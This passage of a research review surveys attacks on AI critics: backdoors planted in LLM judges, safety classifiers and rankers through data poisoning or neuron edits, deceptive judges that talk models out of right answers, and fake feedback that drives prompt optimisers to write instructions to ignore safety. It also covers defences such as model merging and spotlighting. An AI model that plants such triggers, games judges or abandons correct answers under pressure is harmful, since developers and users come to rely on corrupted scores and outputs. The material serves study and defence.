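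A malicious annotator chooses the text and the score, but not which examples end up in the training set. Here the researchers added the trigger to a random set of examples and gave them all a score of 5.

An attacker who supplies poisoned weights controls the whole process. The attacker picks only examples with lower marks and raises those marks to 5, so only the trigger can explain the high mark. Despite the name, the researchers simulated this level by poisoning training data too, rather than editing weights directly.

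The table shows the judge's average mark for the candidate before and after 10% of the judge's data was poisoned. The share of answers that got a 5 after poisoning is in brackets.

| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 (1.25%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
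| Poisoned weights | 1.51 → 4.90 (93.8%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (62.5%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (87.5%) |

The abstract describes the web result as a 20% inflation of the score, or one point on a five-point scale. Only one answer in 80 got full marks, and the two subtler triggers slightly lowered the average. Web poisoning is probably weak because the trigger appears only in answers that already deserve a 5, so the judge can learn to predict the mark from quality and ignore the trigger.

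With full access, the attack almost completely overrides answer quality. The poisoned judge gave the candidate's answers an average score of 4.90, while GPT-4o-mini, serving as an independent judge, gave them 1.61.

A developer might not notice the tampering from the judge's marks on clean answers. Before poisoning, the judge exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's mark on 42.5% of them. Across the nine conditions in the table, the change in that figure after poisoning ranged from a gain of 12.5 points to a loss of 18.7. Some of the losses are large enough to raise suspicion, but disagreement with GPT-4o-mini is a weak sign of poisoning when even the unpoisoned judge matched it less than half the time.

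The researchers also trained judges to give a competitor's model the lowest mark. With full access, this happened at least 96% of the time, but the competitor's answers had already received the lowest mark 69% to 81% of the time, so the attack had little room to lower their scores.

### How little poison is enough

According to the abstract, poisoning 1% of the judge's data tripled the attacker's score, but the figures for this result vary within the paper. In the main text, the score rises from 1.4 to 4.6 and 81.2% of answers get top marks, though in the introduction that share is 76.4%. In the full results in the appendix, the score rises from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double, and 76.3% of answers get top marks.

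All of these figures assume full access, so the attacker chose which 1,000 or so of the 100,000 examples to alter. The attack may also have been less stealthy than the main text suggests. The main text describes a drop of around five points in agreement with GPT-4o-mini, but in the appendix agreement falls from 45% to 22.5% with 1% of the examples poisoned.

The attack also worked on models other than Mistral. With full access and 10% poison, judges built on Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B gave the candidate average scores of 4.81 and 4.69. The trigger didn't have to be in the answer. When the researchers put it in the instruction, 60% of answers got a 5, and when they put it in the rubric, 67.5% did. An attacker who can write prompts or rubrics would therefore not need to control the model being evaluated.

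Judges that pick the better of two answers were harder to corrupt. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, such a judge preferred the candidate to Google's Gemma-9B 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. The style and structure triggers failed even with full access. With only an annotator's access, no trigger helped the candidate.

These failures weaken one of the paper's warnings. Tong and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt a judge trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, by poisoning 2,400 questions and 900 votes. But the estimate relies on the full-access result, and an anonymous voter has at most an annotator's access. At that level, the judge preferred the candidate 25% of the time after 10% of the data was poisoned, down from 27.5% before.

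### Safety classifiers and document rankers

Poisoning 10% of the training data also compromised two other kinds of critic. One was a version of Llama Guard, a small classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. It labelled unsafe text as safe in 82.9% of triggered cases according to the results table, although the abstract gives 89% for the same experiment and a passage in the body gives 83.9%. The rate before poisoning was already 45%, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on clean text stayed at 92.7%, so a routine test would have shown nothing wrong. A developer who uses such a classifier to clean training data could let the attacker's text through.

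The other was a ranker, which orders documents by their relevance to a query. The researchers poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a ranker built on BERT, a much older and smaller language model. The poisoned document ranked first on 96.9% of 6,980 test queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean ranker. A standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.226 to 0.205. If a judge looks up evidence before it marks an answer, a ranker like this could give it the attacker's page even if the judge itself had not been poisoned.

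### Averaging the weights of two judges

Tong and colleagues found it hard to detect triggered answers. A filter that looks for words that make a sentence improbable flagged 93.75% of the answers containing the rare word, but also 82.5% of those without it. They also asked Llama-3.1-70B to look for mismatches between the judge's written feedback and its mark. It flagged only 26.25% of the answers with the rare word and 77.5% of those without it, so the judge's written reasons were not an effective safeguard in this test.

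The most successful defence was model merging, in which a developer averages the weights of separately trained judges. Developers already use it to combine a judge that marks single answers with one that compares pairs. Both judges must start from the same model. Write θ₀ for that model's weights, and Δ_A and Δ_B for the changes that fine-tuning makes in judges A and B. Then

merged judge = ½(θ₀ + Δ_A) + ½(θ₀ + Δ_B) = θ₀ + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B

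If only judge A has a backdoor, the merged judge keeps half of the change that created it. Both judges have learned to assess answers, so the changes behind that skill should overlap and largely survive the averaging. At half strength, the trigger may no longer outweigh the evidence that an answer is bad, which could explain how a backdoor can disappear completely when the weight change behind it is only halved.

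For the judge that marks single answers, merging cut the share of top marks under the full-access attack from 93.8% to 0%. The candidate's average mark fell from 4.90 to 1.62, close to where it started, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of top marks to 6.25%, but the average fell only to 2.79. Showing the judge five worked examples in its prompt left the share at 75%.

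The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attack to near 0% is true only of single marks. For choices between pairs, merging lowered the success rate from 95% to 58.8%, still far above the 22.5% before poisoning. Even for single marks, merging did nothing against the weak web attack, where the average went from 2.33 to 2.38.

Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because both of the merged judges were poisoned, according to the paper. One had learned to give a 5 and the other to choose a particular answer, so their backdoors may have changed the weights in different ways and failed to reinforce each other. If both judges had learned the same response to the same trigger, their weight changes could be nearly identical, and averaging them would preserve the full backdoor.

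A backdoor in the shared starting model would be worse. The formula keeps θ₀ at full strength, so the backdoor survives however many descendants the developer averages, unless fine-tuning happens to weaken it. Merging also requires a common ancestor, so the developer cannot average the weights of judges from unrelated model families in this way, even though those judges are the least likely to share a backdoor.

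### From corrupted marks to a corrupted model

*BadJudge* measures only corrupted evaluation. The researchers did not train another model on the judge's scores, so the study does not show how much of the backdoor would reach a policy. Passing a backdoor from the judge to a policy would probably be difficult, as it is with a reward model.

GRPO standardises scores within each group of attempts, so the size of the inflation does not matter when the attempts are otherwise equally good. In that case, the weak web attack would push the policy as hard as the full-access attack.

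The most reliable trigger in the study was a meaningless rare word, but it is the least suited to a training loop because a policy would almost never write it. A writing style is a better fit because the policy sometimes adopts it. The style trigger earned top marks for 85% of answers when the attacker had an annotator's access.

The backdoor also can't steer the policy if every attempt contains the trigger. All of them would get a 5, none would have an advantage, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. A trigger in the prompt or rubric would often have this result, since every attempt shares them. An attacker could use it to prevent the policy from learning about chosen topics, such as refusing certain requests. But in a loop that trains the next model on high-scoring answers, nearly all the triggered answers would be selected, including the bad ones.

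### Reaching a judge through the web

A judge can inherit a backdoor from the model it was built on. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether someone who can only publish web pages could plant one. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's code.

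The 4B model's headline success rate after all the clean training was 92.7%, where a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9%, which is more relevant for a judge because a judge normally marks each answer once. Inflated marks for half the triggered answers could still be enough to influence a long training run.

Larger models were more vulnerable, with a single-attempt rate of 0.7% at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9% at 1.7 billion. In tests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

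The trigger behind these figures was a file path containing a company's name, which can appear on a user's machine without the attacker putting it there. A rare string of symbols did much worse, with 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% for a single attempt. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because the file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is plausible, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. An ordinary trigger such as a company name would be especially useful for attacking a judge, because policies already write such names.

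The researchers did not test judges, and they say it remains open whether anything more complex than a fixed piece of text would last equally well. A score of 5 is also a fixed output, so a judge that gives it in response to a trigger seems a plausible target.

In this experiment, a poison share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4B model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts. The researchers tested these lower amounts only with the weaker, rare-string trigger, and only in single training runs.

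*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a much smaller number, but for the easier goal of making a model produce gibberish after a trigger. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining. The test did not require the models to follow instructions, or to keep the backdoor through the later training that turns a model into a judge. In a related test, a backdoor switched the model's language to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. These results support the conclusion that a few hundred web pages can plant a simple reaction in a large model, but they do not yet show that those pages can corrupt a judge's marks.

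Whether clean training removes a backdoor may depend on whether it targets the behavior that the backdoor affects. In the agent study, a round of DPO on clean safety conversations only lowered the backdoor's success rate from 92.0% to 91.3%. Clean DPO did switch off the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but the DPO data there taught the model to refuse the kind of harmful request that the backdoor unlocked. By the same logic, training a downloaded model on honest marks might weaken a backdoor that affects marking, as the partial success of further fine-tuning in *BadJudge* suggests.

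### Downloaded datasets and weights

A developer who downloads a dataset may check whether it does any harm by itself. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can fail, because adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request came from a user called Michael, and each answer was a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. When they asked the model general questions as Michael, it answered like someone from that century about 8% of the time.

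They then added 20,000 similar examples with other users' names and modern bird names. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone cannot show whether the old-fashioned manner belongs to the task or to the name. The clean examples show the same task without the manner, so the model links the manner to Michael.

Preference data and marked answers have the same structure, with many clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. A supplier's poisoned dataset could therefore look harmless in a test and become dangerous once the developer mixed it with clean data. Clarke and colleagues did not train a judge, and they found that unrelated clean data did not produce the effect. Still, their result is a reason not to be reassured by a low share of poison.

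Weights carry a similar risk. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Earlier that year, Microsoft had distinguished this threat from malware hidden in a model file. A poisoned model has only learned to behave in a certain way when the trigger appears, so there is no malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

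Another Microsoft team showed that an attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without any training. Their technique, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely uses, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The altered neurons detect a trigger, such as a particular date, and force the model to output the attacker's command. The model behaves normally in standard safety tests.

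This is a more direct form of the full access that *BadJudge* simulated with training data. The demonstration used agents, but the same technique might work on a judge, because a top mark is a much shorter output than a command. An attacker could get in through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system, so judges that a company trains itself are also exposed. Microsoft had not seen any attackers use the technique.

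Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits. Pogorelec writes that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, and Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from. Implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. The comparison would miss a backdoor introduced before the base model's release, such as during pretraining, because the base model and the judge would both contain it.

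## Written critiques that mislead a stronger model

A critic's written comments can change another model's answer without any training, even if the critic is much weaker. Developers already use this to improve answers. In two sets of experiments, weaker models' critiques helped stronger models correct their answers, although some critiques also made correct answers wrong. Other researchers have measured the damage done by critics instructed to mislead.

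### Weak critics that improve stronger models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested "weak-critic strong oversight" in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises its answer given the comment. In one pairing, a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 critiqued the 14-billion-parameter version. The critiques raised the larger model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another pairing, the critic could solve only 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, but its critiques raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems.

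The critic doesn't need to know the answer, because the strong model may be able to find it once the critic points to the right part of the problem. A comment that a condition is missing, or that a boundary case needs checking, can be enough, and noticing such a gap is often easier than solving the problem.

Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. They also tested bad critiques. Where they could, they took a critique that had led Phi-4 to spoil a right answer and attached it to Phi-4's other answers to the same question. On IFEval, at least one of four attempts succeeded 81.6% of the time with such a critique, compared with 84.6% with ordinary critiques and 72.3% with no revision. On GPQA Diamond, however, the bad critiques, which came from an honest but weaker critic, lowered Phi-4's success rate to 68.2%, compared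 with 74.8% with no revision.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called CTRL to train a critic to be useful. The critic comments on a program, another model rewrites it, and the critic is rewarded if the new version passes tests. They built the critic on Qwen2.5-Coder, which solves only 7.9% of the problems in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The critic's feedback still raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five.

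Without this training, the same critic lowered GPT-4o's score to 19.5% after five rounds. Its comments led GPT-4o to break about 31% of its working programs, compared with 15% for the trained critic. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o slightly more than the trained one.

The overall effect of a critic depends on how many answers it spoils and how many it fixes. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model spoils after the critique, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

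accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Critiques can lower a strong model's accuracy more than they can raise it, because most of its answers are already right. If its accuracy is 96.5%, a critic that helped it fix every error would add only 3.5 points, and changing 3.6% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

Xie and colleagues write that critics less capable than the model they advise typically make it worse, but their comparison of untrained critics gave mixed results. A 7B critic lowered a 14B model's score by 9% and made no difference to a 32B model, while a 14B critic raised the 32B model's score by 30%. These critics could see the results of running the code, which probably made their job easier. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, reports that dedicated critics consistently outperform models that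 critique their own work, and lists robustness to attack as an open challenge.

### Judges that try to mislead

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) classifies critics by intent and knowledge. A constructive judge tries to correct mistakes. A hypercritical judge objects to every answer, while a malicious judge objects only to right answers, so the malicious judge must know which answers are right and the hypercritical judge need not.

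One way judges differ is in the knowledge they use. A judge may have no information about the question and only express dissatisfaction. It may rely on what a language model learned in training, which lets it invent plausible objections. Or it may search the web and quote real pages.

The paper illustrates the danger with a question about the chemical symbol for gold. The model correctly answers Au. The judge calls this a common mistake, says people often confuse Au with Ag, and suggests reconsidering. The model then agrees that the answer should be Ag, the symbol for silver. The judge mentioned Ag but gave no evidence for it and never said outright that it was right.

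The experiments used five models, including GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In most tests, the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques, under different instructions. The answering model had instructions to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted.

Even baseless criticism lowered the models' accuracy. When the criticism was picked at random from a short list of discouraging phrases, instead of being written by a language model, GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0%. The accuracy of o4-mini fell from 98% to 93%.

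Invented evidence did more harm to the models without reasoning training. According to the paper's text, Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 89.6% to 68.0% on ARC-Challenge when a hypercritical judge cited made-up studies, whereas stock phrases had lowered its accuracy by only about six points. The starting accuracy in the paper's results table is 95.3%, which would make the drop larger. Another judge was conversational and relied on rhetorical questions. The table below shows accuracy after one critique, in percent. GPQA again refers to the hard science questions.

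| Model and test | No critique | Made-up studies, hypercritical | Made-up studies, malicious | Rhetorical questions, hypercritical | Rhetorical questions, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, ARC | 95.3 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o, ARC | 96.5 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini, ARC | 97.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, GPQA | 38.3 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 9.8 |
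| GPT-4o, GPQA | 44.1 | 33.9 | 18.4 | 38.9 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini, GPQA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 58.1 | 65.3 | 54.3 |

Much of the harm may not show up in overall accuracy. On GPQA, the hypercritical judge with made-up studies lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only one point, while the malicious judge lowered it by 10.6 points, or about 15% of its right answers. The two judges may still be equally persuasive, because a hypercritical judge also objects to wrong answers, and the model fixes some of them, which offsets part of the loss.

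Many of those fixes may be lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. WinoGrande, another test in the study, has only two options, and GPT-4o corrected 66% to 78% of its mistakes there. On SimpleQA, which has no options, it corrected 4% to 15%. Ming and colleagues attribute the differences between tests to difficulty, but the number of options could explain much of them.

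They also conclude that neither style of critique has a consistent advantage across all the models, but each style seems to affect a different kind of model more. On ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, GPT-4o lost more accuracy to critiques with made-up studies, while both reasoning models lost more to critiques with rhetorical questions. This may be because a reasoning model can check a specific false claim, but has nothing to check when the critique only expresses doubt.

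Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 68.0% when it played the hypercritical judge with made-up studies itself, and to 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 played that judge. Rhetorical questions from GPT-4.1 did about the same damage as Qwen's own. The study never paired a language-model judge with a stronger answering model, so the evidence that a weaker critic can do this harm comes from the stock phrases and from the bad critiques that Jin and colleagues reused.

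All these losses happened even though the models were told to assess feedback critically. The study didn't test the models without this instruction, so the instruction may have prevented some errors. But it did not stop GPT-4o from abandoning about 45% of its right answers on ARC-Challenge when the malicious judge cited made-up studies. The instruction gives a model no information about whether a particular objection is true, so the model still has to work that out.

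### Evidence from the web

Ming and colleagues built a question set called WAFER-QA to test judges that quote real sources. They took questions from existing tests and asked a web-searching agent to find evidence for an answer other than the official one. They kept a question only if the agent found plausible evidence in each of three searches. This left 574 questions with a passage containing the answer and 708 without a passage.

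A critique that quoted this evidence reduced accuracy by more than 50% for GPT-4o and o3-mini, while o4-mini lost less. The malicious judge caused the largest drops.

The way the researchers selected the questions makes these results harder to interpret, because some changed answers may be reasonable. One question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic soda bottles, but according to the retrieved evidence, aluminium smelters use coke made from crude oil, which supports aluminium cans. A model that switches to cans has a relevant reason to do so, and the question may be flawed. The questions without a passage also draw on subjects such as business ethics and moral disputes, where experts may disagree.

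This test needs to distinguish giving in to pressure from responding to evidence, as two 2026 benchmarks do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates abandoning a right answer under pressure that adds no new information from correcting a wrong one after relevant evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model both for giving way to mere insistence and for ignoring new evidence. By these standards, a model clearly fails if it abandons an answer because of a stock phrase, but may not fail if it changes its answer because of a relevant web page.

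The questions with a passage provide stronger evidence of a fault. The passage is supposed to settle the answer, so outside evidence for another one should not matter, yet the models showed a similar pattern of losses. The models also handled real ambiguity badly. If two answers are defensible, replacing one with the other is a mistake even when the evidence is real. In a separate test on the questions without a passage, the researchers told the models to acknowledge more than one valid answer where appropriate. GPT-4o did so in 26% of cases with a hypercritical judge and 15% with a malicious one, and no model exceeded 27%.

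The filter also limits how often such an attack could work. Across the tests that supplied passages with the questions, about 10% to 26% of the sampled questions passed it. For the rest, the agent could not reliably find support for a different answer, so an attacker would have to invent it.

### Several rounds of criticism

Ming and colleagues also ran four rounds with a hypercritical judge. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-32B rose and fell from one round to the next. One of the most common patterns was to start with the right answer, then abandon it and return to it twice. A model that treats every objection as a reason to change would behave this way, since the judge objects to the new answer too. Whether the final answer is right may then depend on when the developer stops the loop. The answers of o4-mini were much more stable.

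A malicious judge could do more lasting damage because, once the answer is wrong, it has no reason to object and prompt the model to go back. Ming and colleagues did not report testing this over several rounds. In CTRL, the loop ends when the critic declares a program correct, so a compromised critic could also do harm by approving faulty programs.

### Newer models

The models in the deceptive-judge study date from early 2025 or before. Tests published in 2026 show that some newer models resist baseless criticism well, but others still give in easily. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then challenged each answer with one of two short phrases.

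| Model | Right answers at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half its right answers after a mild question, but under a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern. Neither model corrected more than 11 wrong answers under either challenge, too few to make up for the right answers it abandoned.

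In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models' correct answers to factual multiple-choice questions with eight rounds of unfounded objections. GPT-5.1 kept its answer through every round on 94% of the questions it had answered correctly, GPT-5.2 on 87% and Claude 4.5 on 48%. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection against every model. A weak critic can easily do this, because it only has to name another option.

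The results for GPT-5.2 look very different in these two studies, perhaps because the studies used different questions and worded their challenges differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing tests for not varying the form of the challenge, and cites evidence that models yield at substantially different rates when challenged with a question rather than an assertion. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to criticism in general.

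The most recent of these tests, *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), used image puzzles with computed answers. It measured how often each model changed a right answer after a false assertion, minus how often it did so without any assertion. The difference was 6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 11% for Grok 4.6, 36% for Claude Opus 5, 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models ran with reasoning effort set to low or none, and more reasoning might have helped. Even so, some models released in 2026 abandon many right answers when someone simply contradicts them.

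A model that rarely changes its answers can also be a problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to abandon a right answer, but also the least likely to correct a wrong one. Grok 4.6 was nearly as unlikely to abandon a right answer, and it corrected more of its mistakes. Pulipaka and colleagues found that eight widely used models either yielded under sustained pressure or, when instructed to prioritise accuracy, became cold and dismissive. Developers should aim for a model that responds to good reasons, which is harder to train than one that only holds its position.

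Preference training may make a model more compliant. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, but fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Negative feedback lowered its accuracy by 3 to 4 points early in training and by about 9 points after preference optimisation. The paper concludes that the model treats negative feedback as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence.

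However, constant criticism can help. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini and o4-mini were told that every mathematics answer they gave was incorrect. Their scores fell at first, then recovered and improved. The paper suggests that the criticism made the models recheck their work. A malicious judge that objects selectively would be harder to detect than one that always objects.

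Models may also be less easily misled by a fellow debater than by a judge of their work. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of five debating agents conspired to promote the same wrong answer. Only 3.3% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, although the default model was GPT-4o, which had lost a fifth of its accuracy to stock phrases in another test. The two tests used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

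Defences have had mixed results. *MulFeRL* (2026) reports that wrong verdicts consistently hurt even models trained to use written feedback, but that structuring the feedback reduced the damage. Another defence shows a model how confident it was in its answer, so that it defers to a critique only when it was unsure. Li and colleagues found that this failed for reasoning models, because their confidence barely predicted whether they were right. Inserting random confidence values worked better than using the measured ones.

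These tests of newer models mostly use bare contradictions or suggested answers, so they do not show how well the latest models would resist a malicious critic that quotes real web pages. Most also record only whether each answer is right before and after the challenge. An attacker might want to leave the answer right and add something to it, such as an unnecessary software package.

A bad critique normally affects one answer, but the damage can last if a developer trains on the revisions. Jin and colleagues trained their strong models with the help of critiques, after discarding any that did not lead to a correct answer. This filter works only when the correct answers are known, and it would not necessarily remove a critique that kept the answer correct while adding what an attacker wanted.

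## False scores in automatic prompt improvement

False feedback affects more than a single answer when a developer uses it to rewrite a system's standing instructions. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Microsoft gave harmfulness scores to the model that rewrote the instructions and told it the scores measured helpfulness. The share of harmful requests that the system fulfilled rose from 7% to a peak of 54%. Genuine correctness scores also raised the share, from 8% to 27%.

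### How a model rewrites instructions from scores

A chatbot works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and users normally don't see. The prompt's wording can greatly affect performance, and tuning it by hand is slow. Zhao and colleagues mostly used an automatic method from *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024).

In each step, one model, the worker, answers a batch of queries under the current prompt, and a critic scores the answers. A second model, the optimiser, reads the queries with their answers and scores, writes down what was wrong and how the prompt should change, and then writes a new prompt based on these criticisms. The worker's weights don't change, so everything the system has learned is in the prompt.

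The method can work well with accurate feedback. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve the prompt of the weaker GPT-3.5 on a counting task, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% after 12 rounds of three examples each. They adopted a new prompt only if it beat the previous one on separate validation questions.

Prompt changes have an advantage over weight changes because developers can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one. But Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small edit can have a large effect. Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't restrain behaviour directly, the way a KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

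### Design and measure

GPT-4.1 was both worker and optimiser, and the starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for training and 300 others for testing. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps in batches of 10, which made five passes through the training requests. An open reward model with 27 billion parameters scored helpfulness. A 13-billion-parameter classifier, together with some fixed rules, decided which test answers were harmful. Both critics were much less capable overall than GPT-4.1.

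If ASRₜ is the attack success rate after step t, here the share of test requests that drew a harmful answer, the reported measure is

rise = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, and a developer might stop after any of them. The maximum describes the worst prompt of the run, even if the next step repaired it. It also makes random variation look like a rise, since the highest of 50 noisy measurements tends to be above the true rate. Runs that began with the same model and prompt had starting rates of 7% or 8%, so a difference of a point means little. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the size of the noise is unknown.

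The table shows the main conditions. Some rises differ by a point from the gap between the two rates because of rounding.

| Attacker's change | Score the optimiser received | Starting rate | Highest rate | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries only | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Harmful queries only | Correctness | 8% | 27% | 18 |
| False scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% | 48 |
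| False scores, with GPT-5.1 | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 1% | 24% | 24 |
| Fake feedback in every query | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | 23 |
| Fake feedback in every query | Correctness | 8% | 56% | 48 |
| Fake feedback in 10% of the data | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Fake feedback, with queries marked | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | 7 |

### Harmfulness presented as helpfulness

In the false-score condition, the optimiser was told to maximise helpfulness, but harmful answers received the high scores. The optimiser responded by instructing the worker to help "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations".

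A reinforcement learning policy needs many rewarded examples to change its behaviour, but a prompt optimiser can turn a single example into a general rule. If 7% of answers at the start are harmful and receive a high score, about half of all batches of ten would contain at least one. One such answer may be enough for the optimiser to write an instruction against refusing, which then applies to every query.

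Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently from TextGrad, produced a rise almost as large, at 45 points. GPT-5.1 began with a much lower rate than GPT-4.1 but still reached 24%. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) also found that prompt optimisers aimed at unsafe behaviour made answers more dangerous across several model families, most of all in open-weight models.

These peaks may have been brief. The false score averaged only 0.18 over the GPT-4.1 run, and with Trace it averaged 0.08, no higher than at the start. If this score is on the same scale as the attack success rate, as the matching starting values suggest, most prompts were far less harmful than the worst one. Saved copies of the prompt also varied in how much they allowed refusals. After one pass through the training requests, the prompt had grown from five words to about a thousand and allowed refusals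 only where the metric penalised an answer. The second pass restored refusals for prohibited activities, the third removed almost all refusals, and the fourth restored some.

So the harm to users would depend on which prompt the developer kept. A validation check like the one in the original TextGrad experiments would make the harm worse, because it would select prompts by their false scores and tend to keep the most harmful ones. If the validation scores were accurate, the same check might reject those prompts.

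### Fake feedback inside queries

An attacker may be able to mislead the optimiser without access to the critic. In the fake-feedback attack, each query ended with a fake score, which was high if the query was likely to draw a harmful answer and low otherwise. Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker could learn which queries to favour by testing the public chatbot. The reward model's helpfulness scores were not tampered with, but the attack success rate still rose by 23 points, whereas it fell by 2 points with the same kind of queries without the fake text.

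The attack works because the optimiser receives the queries and the real feedback as one stream of text, and can mistake part of a query for a score. Zhao and colleagues defended against it by putting a marker before and after each query, which cut the rise from 23 points to 7. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without an attack, so the only visible drawback was slightly longer inputs. The defence did not remove the whole effect, since harmful queries alone had lowered the rate.

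Keegan Hines, who worked on this study, also worked on an earlier one that advised against relying on such markers. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document. Markers at the start and end of the document cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 60% to about 30%, but Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the format could insert markers of their own. Replacing every space with a special character cut the rate to about 3%.

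Zhao and colleagues did not report any tests with forged markers. *LTBD* (2026) tested forgery against a different defence, in which the boundary markers are patterns the model has learned rather than ordinary text, and reports that the defence stayed highly robust against five kinds of forgery. But any marking works only if the model does not follow instructions in the marked text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for every reversible marking, some possible model would still follow those instructions. The paper's formal analysis cannot check whether a real model is like this.

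Marking the queries also does nothing against the false-score attack, because there the false numbers arrive where the optimiser expects genuine feedback.

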